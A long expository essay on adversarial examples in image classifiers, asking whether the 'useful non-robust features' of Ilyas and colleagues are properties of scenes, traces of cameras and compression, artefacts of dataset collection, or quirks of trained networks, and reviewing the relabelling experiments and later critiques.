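# Whether predictive non-robust image features pick out real properties of scenes

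## What a predictive non-robust feature is

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture, stored as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as frog, truck or school bus. To build one, engineers gather a large set of pictures that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the millions of numerical weights in a neural network until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. A large enough network can memorise those pictures, so engineers keep other labelled pictures back as a held-out test set. The network's accuracy on the test set shows how well its training carries over to new pictures from the same source. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which holds colour thumbnails 32 pixels square in ten classes, and ImageNet, whose standard version holds over a million photographs in a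 thousand classes.

Accurate classifiers of this kind can mislabel an image after changes too small for people to notice. In 2013, as a news feature in Communications of the ACM recounts, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google made such changes to the pixels of a picture of a yellow school bus, and a network labelled the result an ostrich. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. To make one, an attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel most increases the network's error, changes the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeats this while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit is often 8 units per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

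Earlier explanations mostly treated networks' vulnerability to tiny changes in an image as an aberration, caused by the large number of pixels or by chance patterns in the training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that many perturbations alter patterns that help to label new pictures. A floppy ear is still evidence of a dog after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern might be just as good a clue to the class, but a tiny change could hide it or turn it into the pattern of another class. If that is right, networks have picked up something in photographs that predicts what the photographs show and that people miss. What that something is remains disputed, partly because the formal definition covers less than the phrase "non-robust feature" suggests.

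### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from an image x to a number. They shift and scale each feature so that, over the whole distribution of images, it has mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, multiplying a feature by a thousand would make it look a thousand times better. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

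where E is the average over labelled images from the distribution. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so a useful feature is one that points the right way on average.

Now let an attacker add to each image the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second even for γ = 0. The attacker can push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

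In this scheme, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the class from its sign. Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, regardless of whether they are robust. Adversarial training instead minimises the network's error on images after the worst permitted perturbation, which discourages reliance on non-robust features.

Later papers define non-robust features differently. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, extend the formulas to many classes and stress that the relevant features belong to the data, correlated with the label across the distribution regardless of what any particular network does. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use the perturbation that most increases the error of a whole trained network, rather than the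 one that is worst for the feature itself. Under this definition, a feature might be non-robust relative to one network and robust relative to another. They also describe non-robust features as patterns that people cannot interpret, a condition that is not in the 2019 formulas. Human perception affects the 2019 definition only through the choice of Δ, which researchers set so that the permitted changes are hard to see.

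### Two measurements

Suppose we measure only two numbers, A and B, in each image. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. B averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. B is much smaller than A, but it varies less relative to its average. If both are normally distributed within each class, the sign of A gives the right label for 84% of images, because each class mean is one standard deviation from zero. The sign of B is right for 98%, because its class means are two standard deviations from zero.

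An attacker may shift each measurement by 0.1 against the true label. The average of A falls from 1 to 0.9, which hardly matters. The average of B falls from 0.02 to −0.08, which is eight standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

The formulas require each measurement to have unit variance. The variance of A over both classes together is 1 from the spread within a class plus 1 from the gap between the means, so its overall standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. For B the variance is 0.0001 + 0.0004, and the standard deviation is about 0.0224. Dividing the class means by these standard deviations gives the usefulness. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) derived that the attacked value of any linear feature is its usefulness minus a term proportional to the size of the attack. For a single measurement, that term is the shift divided by the overall standard deviation,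 which is 0.07 for A and about 4.5 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±1 | ±0.02 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy after a shift of 0.1 against the label | about 82% | almost 0 |
| Usefulness, E[y·f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.64 | about −3.6 |

(An ordinary correlation cannot reach −3.6. The figure can, because the scaling comes from clean images and the attacked values lie far outside their range.)

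So A is a robust feature and B is a useful non-robust one, and B is the better predictor. Someone who cares only about test accuracy has no reason to leave B out. If A and B vary independently within a class, the most accurate linear rule is the sign of A + 200·B. This rule labels almost 99% of clean images correctly, but practically none after the attack.

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how far the attacker may shift it. With a shift of 0.01, B would still be right for 84% of images and would count as robust, while a shift of 1.5 would defeat A as well. The size of the shift matters relative to the natural spread of the data, and 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for A but ten standard deviations for B. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clouds of data. Vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance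 and distance in units of the data's own spread. For a given total variance, it is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. In their model, adversarial training has the same effect as assuming that directions like B are noisier than they are.

So far B is only a number with a distribution. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. B might respond to the fine structure of fur, if cat hair differs slightly from dog hair at the scale of single pixels. If most of the cat pictures came from a website that saves its files with particular JPEG compression settings, B might respond to the rounding errors those settings leave behind. B might also track sharpness, if the person who assembled the cat pictures threw out the slightly blurred ones and nobody did so for the dogs. In all three cases the class means are ±0.02, the accuracy is 98% and the attacked usefulness is −3.6. The formulas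 can't distinguish these cases because they contain only a feature, a label, a distribution and a set of perturbations, with no term for how the correlation arose. A held-out test set can't distinguish them either, because its cat pictures come from the same website and were selected by the same person.

Goh pointed out that the definition is loose in another respect. A third measurement, C, could average 0 in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.01, and so have no bearing on the label. The mixture A + 100·C has a usefulness of 0.58, and the shift of 0.1 lowers it to about −5.3. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though only A, which is robust, makes it predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that their relabelling experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation of what their networks learned. That seems a fair reply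 for those networks, but it depends on the experiments, because the definition alone doesn't exclude such mixtures.

### Terms that often stand in for it

Papers often use "non-robust" to mean "imperceptible" or "high-frequency", and sometimes "spurious", but these words describe different sets of patterns. For example, *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces non-robust features as "subtle, high-frequency patterns that predict labels but remain imperceptible to humans".

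Non-robust features can be visible, because robustness depends on which changes an attacker may make, not on human eyesight. For example, most people can see the edge between two flat grey areas that differ by six brightness steps out of 255. An attacker who may change every pixel by eight steps can reverse that edge, so a feature that measures it is non-robust. A feature can also be robust but nearly invisible. Suppose a fine checkerboard is added to grey pictures 224 pixels square, changing each pixel by one step, with opposite signs in the two classes. Hardly anyone would notice it. But researchers often limit a perturbation by its total size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The checkerboard has size 0.88 by this measure, so an attacker limited to 0.5, a common setting, cannot cancel it.

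A pattern's frequency is how quickly it varies across the picture. A gradual change from a bright sky to dark ground is low-frequency, and a change from each pixel to the next is high-frequency. The belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency had some early support. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found them more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are, but cautioned that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a network robust. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) called it a fallacy to infer that perturbations are high-frequency because they are imperceptible. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. These were high frequencies for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies for those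 trained on ImageNet. On the larger datasets, people could not see perturbations confined to low frequencies.

More recent work supports this and suggests that the network's design also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbouring patches, with vision transformers, which can relate distant patches from the start. The damage came from a perturbation's middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and from its low and middle frequencies in transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. These results are evidence about features only to the extent that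 perturbations work by changing features, but they are enough to show that we can't infer a feature's frequency from its being non-robust.

"Spurious" is the most loaded of these words, because calling a non-robust feature spurious already takes a position on where it comes from. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use it for features that correlate with the label but are irrelevant to what makes the label true. A standard example is a background such as grass behind a cow, which is spurious but robust because it is plainly visible and no small perturbation removes it. If B measures the fine structure of fur, it is non-robust, but there is a strong case that it is relevant. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more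 than ordinary networks did. They attribute this to the attacker's limited total budget, which has to be spread more thinly when the network uses extra cues. So training against non-robust features can increase reliance on spurious ones.

Zhang and colleagues take that position in how they name a set of images. They compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and called the 5,002 images that only the ordinary network got right the "Spurious Set". Fragile cues may well explain those successes, but the comparison does not show that the cues are irrelevant to the objects. Their main finding is that removing the high frequencies let the ordinary network correctly label up to 31.8% of the 2,140 images that only the adversarially trained network had got right. This suggests that fragile cues had misled the ordinary network on some unaltered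 images. They present this as a challenge to the view that non-robust features help, but it is compatible with the formal definition, which only requires a feature to be right on average. B, for example, is wrong for about 2% of images even without an attack.

An overfitted pattern holds in the training pictures by chance and fails on new ones from the same source. A useful feature must be predictive across the whole distribution, so a useful non-robust feature cannot be merely overfitted, and B's 98% holds for new images. A watermark on a handful of frog pictures in the training set might be an example of the reverse, a robust feature that is not useful, because no small perturbation erases it and it predicts nothing elsewhere. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, use this distinction to argue against the view that networks are fragile only because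 they rely on patterns that do not generalise. Better training might cure that kind of fragility, but removing such flaws will not be enough if the fragile patterns are useful.

### Where a pattern can come from

The imaging chain is the series of steps that turns light from a scene into the file a network receives. The light first passes through a lens, which blurs it slightly. A sensor then turns the light into numbers and adds noise. In most cameras each point on the sensor records only one of three colours, so software fills in the other two from neighbouring points. The software may then reduce noise, sharpen edges and compress the file. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 frequencies and rounds the amounts, usually most coarsely for the finest detail. Each of these steps can leave an acquisition or processing trace.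 Researchers also add steps of their own. For example, Mouton and colleagues shrank their medical images from 64 pixels square to 32.

A trace left by the camera or software predicts a label only if something links it to the class. If every picture went through the same camera and software, the traces would be much the same for cats and dogs. Often the link comes from how the dataset was collected, meaning which images were chosen and how they were labeled. Moayeri and colleagues cite systems for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on markers specific to particular hospitals and did badly at new ones. The link can also come from the scene. People photograph nocturnal animals in poor light, so the pictures tend to have more sensor noise. A feature that measured this noise would respond to the camera, but its correlation with the label would still depend on a fact about the animals.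 Collection can also matter when no trace is involved. Engstrom and colleagues mention a classifier that associates a green background with frogs. The green is in the scene, but how well it predicts "frog" depends on which frog pictures someone chose.

Mouton and colleagues tested networks on medical images altered by blur, noise, JPEG compression and other corruptions. On tissue slides, the accuracy of an ordinary network, averaged over the classes, fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, and that of an adversarially trained network fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. These results link non-robust features to poor performance on altered images, but they do not show whether the features are properties of the scene or traces left in the file, because blurring a photograph destroys the fine structure of fur as well as the marks of compression.

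The correlation between B and the label exists whether or not anyone trains a network, so a network cannot make a feature useful. It does determine which of the many useful functions of an image it gives weight to, and Engstrom and colleagues allow that some may be learnable only by certain network designs. A network can also be sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with any useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network and do not transfer to others. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, flaws specific to one set of weights.

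The patterns may therefore be properties of the photographed things, as real as fur but too fine or faint for humans to see. They may be traces of the imaging chain that the way the images were collected has tied to the labels, or products of the collection alone. They may also depend mainly on the network's own processing. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued for treating some of them as artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or process interacts with the world. The origins may also be mixed, either because different features in the same network have different origins or because a single feature depends on several steps at once. For example, the noise in a photograph of a badger at night depends on the sensor, the darkness and the badger's nocturnal habits.

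## Evidence that imperceptible features carry over to new images

Measurement B is invented, and real photographs might contain nothing like it. Nobody can list the features of a large network and check each one against the two formulas, so Ilyas and colleagues worked indirectly. They altered the training pictures so that only some features still matched the labels, trained a new network on them, and tested it on ordinary pictures. If the new network does well, what it learned from the altered pictures must also help to label ordinary ones.

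### Filtering the training pictures through a network

In one experiment, researchers tried to keep only robust features. They used the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its final weighted sums. Anything the network uses to choose a class must appear in that list. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a truck. They changed the truck's pixels over a thousand small steps until the network produced nearly the same list for it as for the frog, then labeled the result a frog. The new picture should contain what the network responds to in the frog, and everything else in it should come from the truck. Because they chose the starting pictures at random, what remains of those pictures is, on average, unrelated to the labels.

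They called this the robust, or "robustified", dataset. As a control, they made a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. They then used standard training to train new networks on each dataset and tested them on CIFAR-10's original test images, both unaltered and under attacks of limited total size.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
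|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on robustified pictures withstood attacks far better than an ordinary one, although its training included no attacks. So a network's fragility depends partly on the pictures it is trained on, not only on the training method. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the one they used to make the pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode the first network's weights.

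The control pictures mostly look like their starting pictures, so a person might see a truck labeled "frog", yet a network can evidently learn a lot from them. But the 87.7% does not measure non-robust features alone, because an ordinary network also uses robust features and the procedure did not limit how much the pixels could change.

The filtering used to make the "robustified" pictures was also imperfect. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, their network labelled 84.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 2.0% under an attack of 8 brightness steps per pixel, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at that strength also affected separately trained copies of the network, which they interpret as a sign that it had gone back to using non-robust features. They then repeated the filtering with this network and got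 pictures that looked like those of the control. They explain that robust features are partly built out of many non-robust ones, so a dataset that preserves the robust features cannot ensure that a network uses them in a robust way. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training pictures affects fragility, but it doesn't show that anyone can separate the two kinds of feature.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

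The more important experiment isolates non-robust features by limiting the size of the change. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training picture. They perturbed the picture to make the network assign it to the target class, then labeled it with that class. The perturbation's total size was at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the larger ImageNet pictures, too little for people to notice. They then trained a second network from scratch on these pictures. Its training labels would all look wrong to a person, except where a random target happened to be the true class. They tested this network on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

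In the random version of the experiment, each picture's target was equally likely to be any class. In the fixed version, each picture's target was the next class on the list, so the target for every dog was frog and the target for every frog was horse. The experiment was run on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which gathers 203 of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

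| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 11% |

The 64.4% score on Restricted ImageNet is evidence of learning, but it is harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 result because 118 of the 203 classes are dog breeds. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Training on the relabelled pictures wouldn't favour that answer, however. In the random version, all nine labels are about equally common, and in the fixed version, the dog pictures, which are the majority, have the label of the next group. A network that had learned only the most common label would therefore do very badly on the test.

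### Why the fixed targets matter

The fixed version gives stronger evidence despite its lower accuracy, as the example of A and B shows. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker shifts both measurements by 0.1 towards the target and swaps all the labels. The pictures now labelled positive come from the class in which A averages −1 and B averages −0.02. The shift raises these averages to −0.9 and 0.08. A still indicates the old class, but B has a spread of only 0.01, so it now matches the new label in practically every picture.

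The best linear rule for the altered pictures relies mainly on B and gives A a small negative weight. This rule classifies about 97% of unaltered pictures correctly, because B predicts the true labels well. A network that had relied on A would have learned the reverse of A's true relationship to the labels and would misclassify 84% of unaltered pictures.

With random targets, each new label covers equal numbers of pictures from both classes, so A starts with no relation to the new labels. The attack then raises A's average to 0.1 under the positive label and lowers it to −0.1 under the negative one. This signal is faint but has the right sign, so a network could learn from it. Some of the accuracy in the random version could therefore come from robust features that the attack has shifted slightly, an effect researchers call leakage.

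Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured some of this leakage. Goh took ten features, one for each class, from a linear CIFAR-10 classifier built to withstand attacks. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its robustness can be proved. Goh then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only these ten features. With random targets, it labelled 23.5% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares this with an overall accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of its accuracy than the comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more.

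With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no evidence of leakage there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was a fair concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target version.

To check the same point another way, Ilyas and colleagues made a second set of fixed-target pictures, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small changes to a picture rarely alter such a network's predictions, so these perturbations should contain little that a new network could use. They scored the new networks on the unaltered test pictures against both the true labels and labels moved one place down the list.

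| Network used to compute the perturbations | Correct by the true labels | Correct by the moved labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network learned from the visible content when the perturbations contained little of use, and it classified most frogs as horses. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, its predictions matched them much more often than they matched the visible content, although both fit its training labels. About 40% of its predictions matched neither set of labels, so it had not learned the task well. But its accuracy was above 40%, whereas relying on visible content alone would have pushed it below 10%.

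Later experiments support these results. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The second figure is ten points lower than in the original experiment, but still far above chance. In 2026, Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They also did well above chance on the other three sets, and again when the limit was 8 steps. Since Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, some of this accuracy may come from leakage. Their results make it likely that useful non-robust features are common outside everyday photographs, but don't show how much of the accuracy comes from those features.

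### Transfer between designs

Perturbations computed on one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a common convolutional design called ResNet-50. They also measured how often perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often. The pattern was the same when an attack counted as a success only if the network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

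We would expect this if the perturbations contain patterns that several designs can use. However, five designs is a small sample, and designs that process pictures much as a ResNet-50 does might score high on both measures for that reason alone. The result links learning from perturbations to being fooled by them, but it does not show whether the common factor is in the pictures or in how the networks process them.

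### From test accuracy to "the data"

The case for useful non-robust features goes from the test score to a claim about the data in six steps:

1. In the fixed-target pictures, robust features match the wrong labels. Only what the perturbations changed matches the labels in a way that could help on unaltered pictures.
2. A network trained on these pictures labels 43.7% of CIFAR-10's unaltered test pictures correctly, far more than guessing or robust features would allow.
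3. So patterns that the network learned from the perturbations also occur in unaltered pictures, where they match the true labels.
4. Neither network saw the test pictures during training, so the match is not an accident of the training pictures.
5. The perturbations were small, so small changes are enough to reverse these patterns.
6. Therefore the data contain useful non-robust features.

The first five steps are well supported for CIFAR-10. The sixth is ambiguous because "the data" can mean at least three things. If it means the files, the conclusion follows, since some function of the pixel values correlates with the labels in both the training and test files. If it means the photographed scenes, the conclusion also requires that the correlation exists because of what frogs and trucks are like. If it means the collection, the conclusion requires instead that the correlation exists because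 of how people chose and labelled the pictures.

None of the five steps establishes either premise. Ilyas and colleagues describe the features as "inherent to the data distribution", and a distribution of labelled files reflects the cameras, software and people that helped produce them. The relabelling experiment would succeed equally well whether B measured fur, compression or sharpness.

### Whether the second network only copies the first

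Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation for the second network's success. The new labels come from a trained network's answers, so they contain information about that network. A second network that learns to reproduce those answers will partly reproduce the first network's abilities. Researchers call this distillation and normally use it deliberately to train one network to imitate another.

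Wallace showed that a network trained only on wrongly labelled, unperturbed pictures can still label many new pictures correctly. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it labelled 63.1% of the test pictures correctly. He then ran it on the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it mislabelled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes labelled 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. In another experiment, he took a network that recognised handwritten digits and had it assign digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures, with those labels, recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

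So a network can learn a task from pictures that appear to have nothing to do with it. In the relabelling experiment, the second network receives a record of how the first one responds. This weakens the idea that the perturbation adds a faint image of a horse to the frog, which the second network then learns to detect.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this kind of copying is what they had in mind. The second network can have a different design from the first, so it must be learning the first network's features rather than copying its weights. If those features did not predict labels in new pictures, the second network would fail on new pictures. They interpreted Wallace's experiment the same way. In their example, a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns the association, which often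 holds in the test set.

In his smallest example, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points on a plane and trained a small network until it had memorised all of them. A second network, trained only on perturbed points with the wrong labels, gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. The second network can therefore score above chance by copying what the first memorised, even when no feature predicts the labels. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the test pictures were new to both networks, so memorised labels would not have helped.

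There is also direct evidence that a network's wrong answers are not always enough to teach another network its abilities. Nakkiran made perturbations that fool the first network but contain no useful feature. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on relabelled pictures with such perturbations, the networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. These labels also agreed with the first network's answers, so the new networks should have learned about as much as the others if agreement were all that mattered. Distillation describes how the second network gets its features, which is compatible with those features predicting the labels of new pictures.

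### Whether the features are useful in general

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture, removing added noise, or matching two altered versions of the same picture. Non-robust features that were useful in ordinary training with labels were of little use in these settings, while robust features stayed useful. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

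This finding is consistent with the test scores, because usefulness in the 2019 sense requires only a correlation with the label. But a feature that helped with many tasks would be more likely to reflect something important in the scene. A pattern that tracks the label only because of how someone sorted the pictures might well be useless to a network that never sees labels. So might a real but faint property of fur, if it does little to help predict the hidden part of a picture. The finding therefore limits the sense in which these features are useful, but doesn't show whether they come from the scenes or from how the pictures were sorted.

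### Whether this is ordinary reliance on superficial correlations

Some researchers who study how networks handle altered images accepted the results but found them unsurprising, because they considered it well known that networks rely on superficial statistics of their training images and fail when those statistics change. They regarded an adversarial perturbation as the worst possible change of that kind. They pointed to networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, yet the networks classified about half of them correctly among a thousand classes.

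This result strengthens the case for imperceptible features because, unlike the relabelling experiments, it involves correct labels, no perturbations and no first network to copy. Neither leakage nor distillation can therefore explain the 50%. The objectors also argued that adversarial training mostly replaces superficial cues with other superficial cues. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

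Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as another example of networks learning from patterns that look meaningless to people, but they disagreed about how surprising the findings were. They said most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better networks would not have, and had not connected it with features that help on new images.

The two sides agree about nearly all the facts, but the objection also calls the features "superficial", which the experiments don't justify. The high frequencies of a photograph include the texture of fur and feathers, along with sensor noise and traces of sharpening and compression. A network that classifies half of ImageNet correctly from this mixture might be relying on any of them. "Superficial" is a fair description if the network relies on traces of compression, but much less so if it relies on the texture of feathers.

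More recent results on ImageNet also suggest that fine detail does not determine a network's answer by itself. Zhang and colleagues took images that an ordinary network got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right, and combined their high frequencies with the low frequencies of images that both networks got right. The ordinary network repeated its mistake in only 0.17% of random pairs, though it should have done so often if the fine detail alone had caused the mistake. When they put an image back together from its own high and low frequencies, the mistake returned in 99.9% of cases. At least in these images, the network's response depends on how fine detail lines up with the larger shapes. We would expect this if the network were detecting something like fur, which follows the outline of an animal. But it doesn't rule out processing traces, because sharpening and compression also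 act differently at edges than on flat areas.

Fine detail seems to help more often than it hurts. The images that only the ordinary network got right outnumber those that only the adversarially trained one got right by more than two to one. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of the high frequencies from the larger group, the ordinary network's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 23.7%. Some of that drop is to be expected whatever the network relies on, because it had labelled every image in the group correctly and any change could only lower its score. So large a drop still suggests that fine detail was important to many of these successes.

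### What a shared test set cannot show

All of these scores may partly reflect how the images were collected and processed, rather than what the scenes contain. A benchmark's creators normally gather one large collection of images, process it in one way and then split it into training and test sets, so any pattern introduced by the source websites or the resizing software appears in both sets.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers had built to check whether years of reuse had made networks too well adapted to the original test images. The network trained on random targets scored 55% on it, down from 63.3% on the original, and the one trained on fixed targets scored 44%, about the same as before. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between the two test sets would predict, which makes it unlikely that the original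 scores depended on peculiarities of those particular test images. But people who build a new test set for the same benchmark have good reason to imitate the old one's sources and processing, and to the extent that they do, traces of those sources and processing will help the network on the new set too.

Mouton and colleagues moved further from the training conditions by testing networks on their corrupted medical images. The networks trained on relabelled pictures dropped to just above chance on most of the sets but still did well on the pneumonia X-rays. The ordinary networks also did worse on the corrupted images, and neither drop shows whether the features came from the tissue or the scanner. Mouton and colleagues suggest independently sourced images as a useful next test.

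Such a test would train a network on fixed targets, then measure its accuracy on pictures of the same classes from other cameras, websites and photographers. Suppose B had learned to tell cats from dogs by one website's compression settings. Its accuracy would fall from 98% to about 50% on pictures from a site that uses the same settings for both animals. If B measured fur instead, its accuracy would stay near 98%, provided the new pictures were equally sharp. High accuracy on the new pictures would be strong evidence against explanations that depend on one collection, unless both collections happened to link processing to class in the same way. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a different lens or a stronger noise filter can remove real fur texture as easily as a processing trace. Distinguishing these two causes would require varying the camera and the processing while keeping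 the animals the same.

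## Whether the features lie in the data or in the trained network

Some perturbations might fool a network without changing anything predictive in the image. Training fits the network's weights to a set of images, and its output for slightly different inputs can vary in ways that nothing in the images explains. Engstrom and colleagues describe a simple version of this rival account, in which the network puts a large weight on a pattern that does not help it classify natural images, so slightly altering that pattern changes its answer.

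The relabelling experiments are evidence against this account for the perturbations they used, but they don't show how common the other sort of perturbation is. They also don't rule out that separately trained networks share a fragile way of processing patterns that are not themselves fragile.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

An attack meant to make a network label a picture of a dog "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran looked for perturbations without such clues, using eleven networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The attack changed the pixels in small steps, and each step pushed one network towards "plane" and the other ten towards "dog". Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on newly trained networks and used them to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment.

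| Attack and limit | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Relabelling: correct by true labels | Relabelling: correct by moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 steps per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, 8 steps per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, total size 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

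The new attack almost always fooled the network it targeted but almost never fooled another network. A network trained on the relabelled pictures learned to classify by their visible content, so it gave most test pictures the label listed just after the correct one.

The 2.5% slightly overstates the case. Pushing ten networks towards "dog" adds faint evidence for the dog, which the relabelling pairs with the wrong class, so it could outweigh a little evidence for the plane. The random-target version avoids this problem because the added evidence has no regular relation to the new label, but Crawford and colleagues still got only the 11.3% mentioned earlier. So these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that another network can use.

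Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause of fragility. They also added the new perturbations to their earlier plot of learning against transfer. The new point fit the existing trend, because the perturbations did not transfer and networks trained on them learned nothing from them. Since 2019, the two sides have agreed that some adversarial perturbations come from useful features and others do not.

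Nakkiran also built a problem in which fragility comes from training alone. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Average brightness separates the two classes by a wide margin. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of half a percent of the distance from black to white changed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its output very sharply between nearly identical pictures, which left it fragile everywhere.

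This example also supports Nakkiran's stronger objection that the 2019 definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a second function could equal average brightness for every picture the source can produce and reverse its sign for every other picture. The noise in each pixel has a fixed maximum, and among 3,072 values some will be very close to it, so a tiny change is enough to make a picture the source can't produce. The second function is therefore exactly as useful as brightness but completely fragile, and the fragility comes from how someone defined the function. We therefore learn little about the data from the mere existence of a useful non-robust feature. The experiments are needed to support the more interesting claim that the data contain faint regularities beyond the robust ones.

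### Which kind ordinary attacks use

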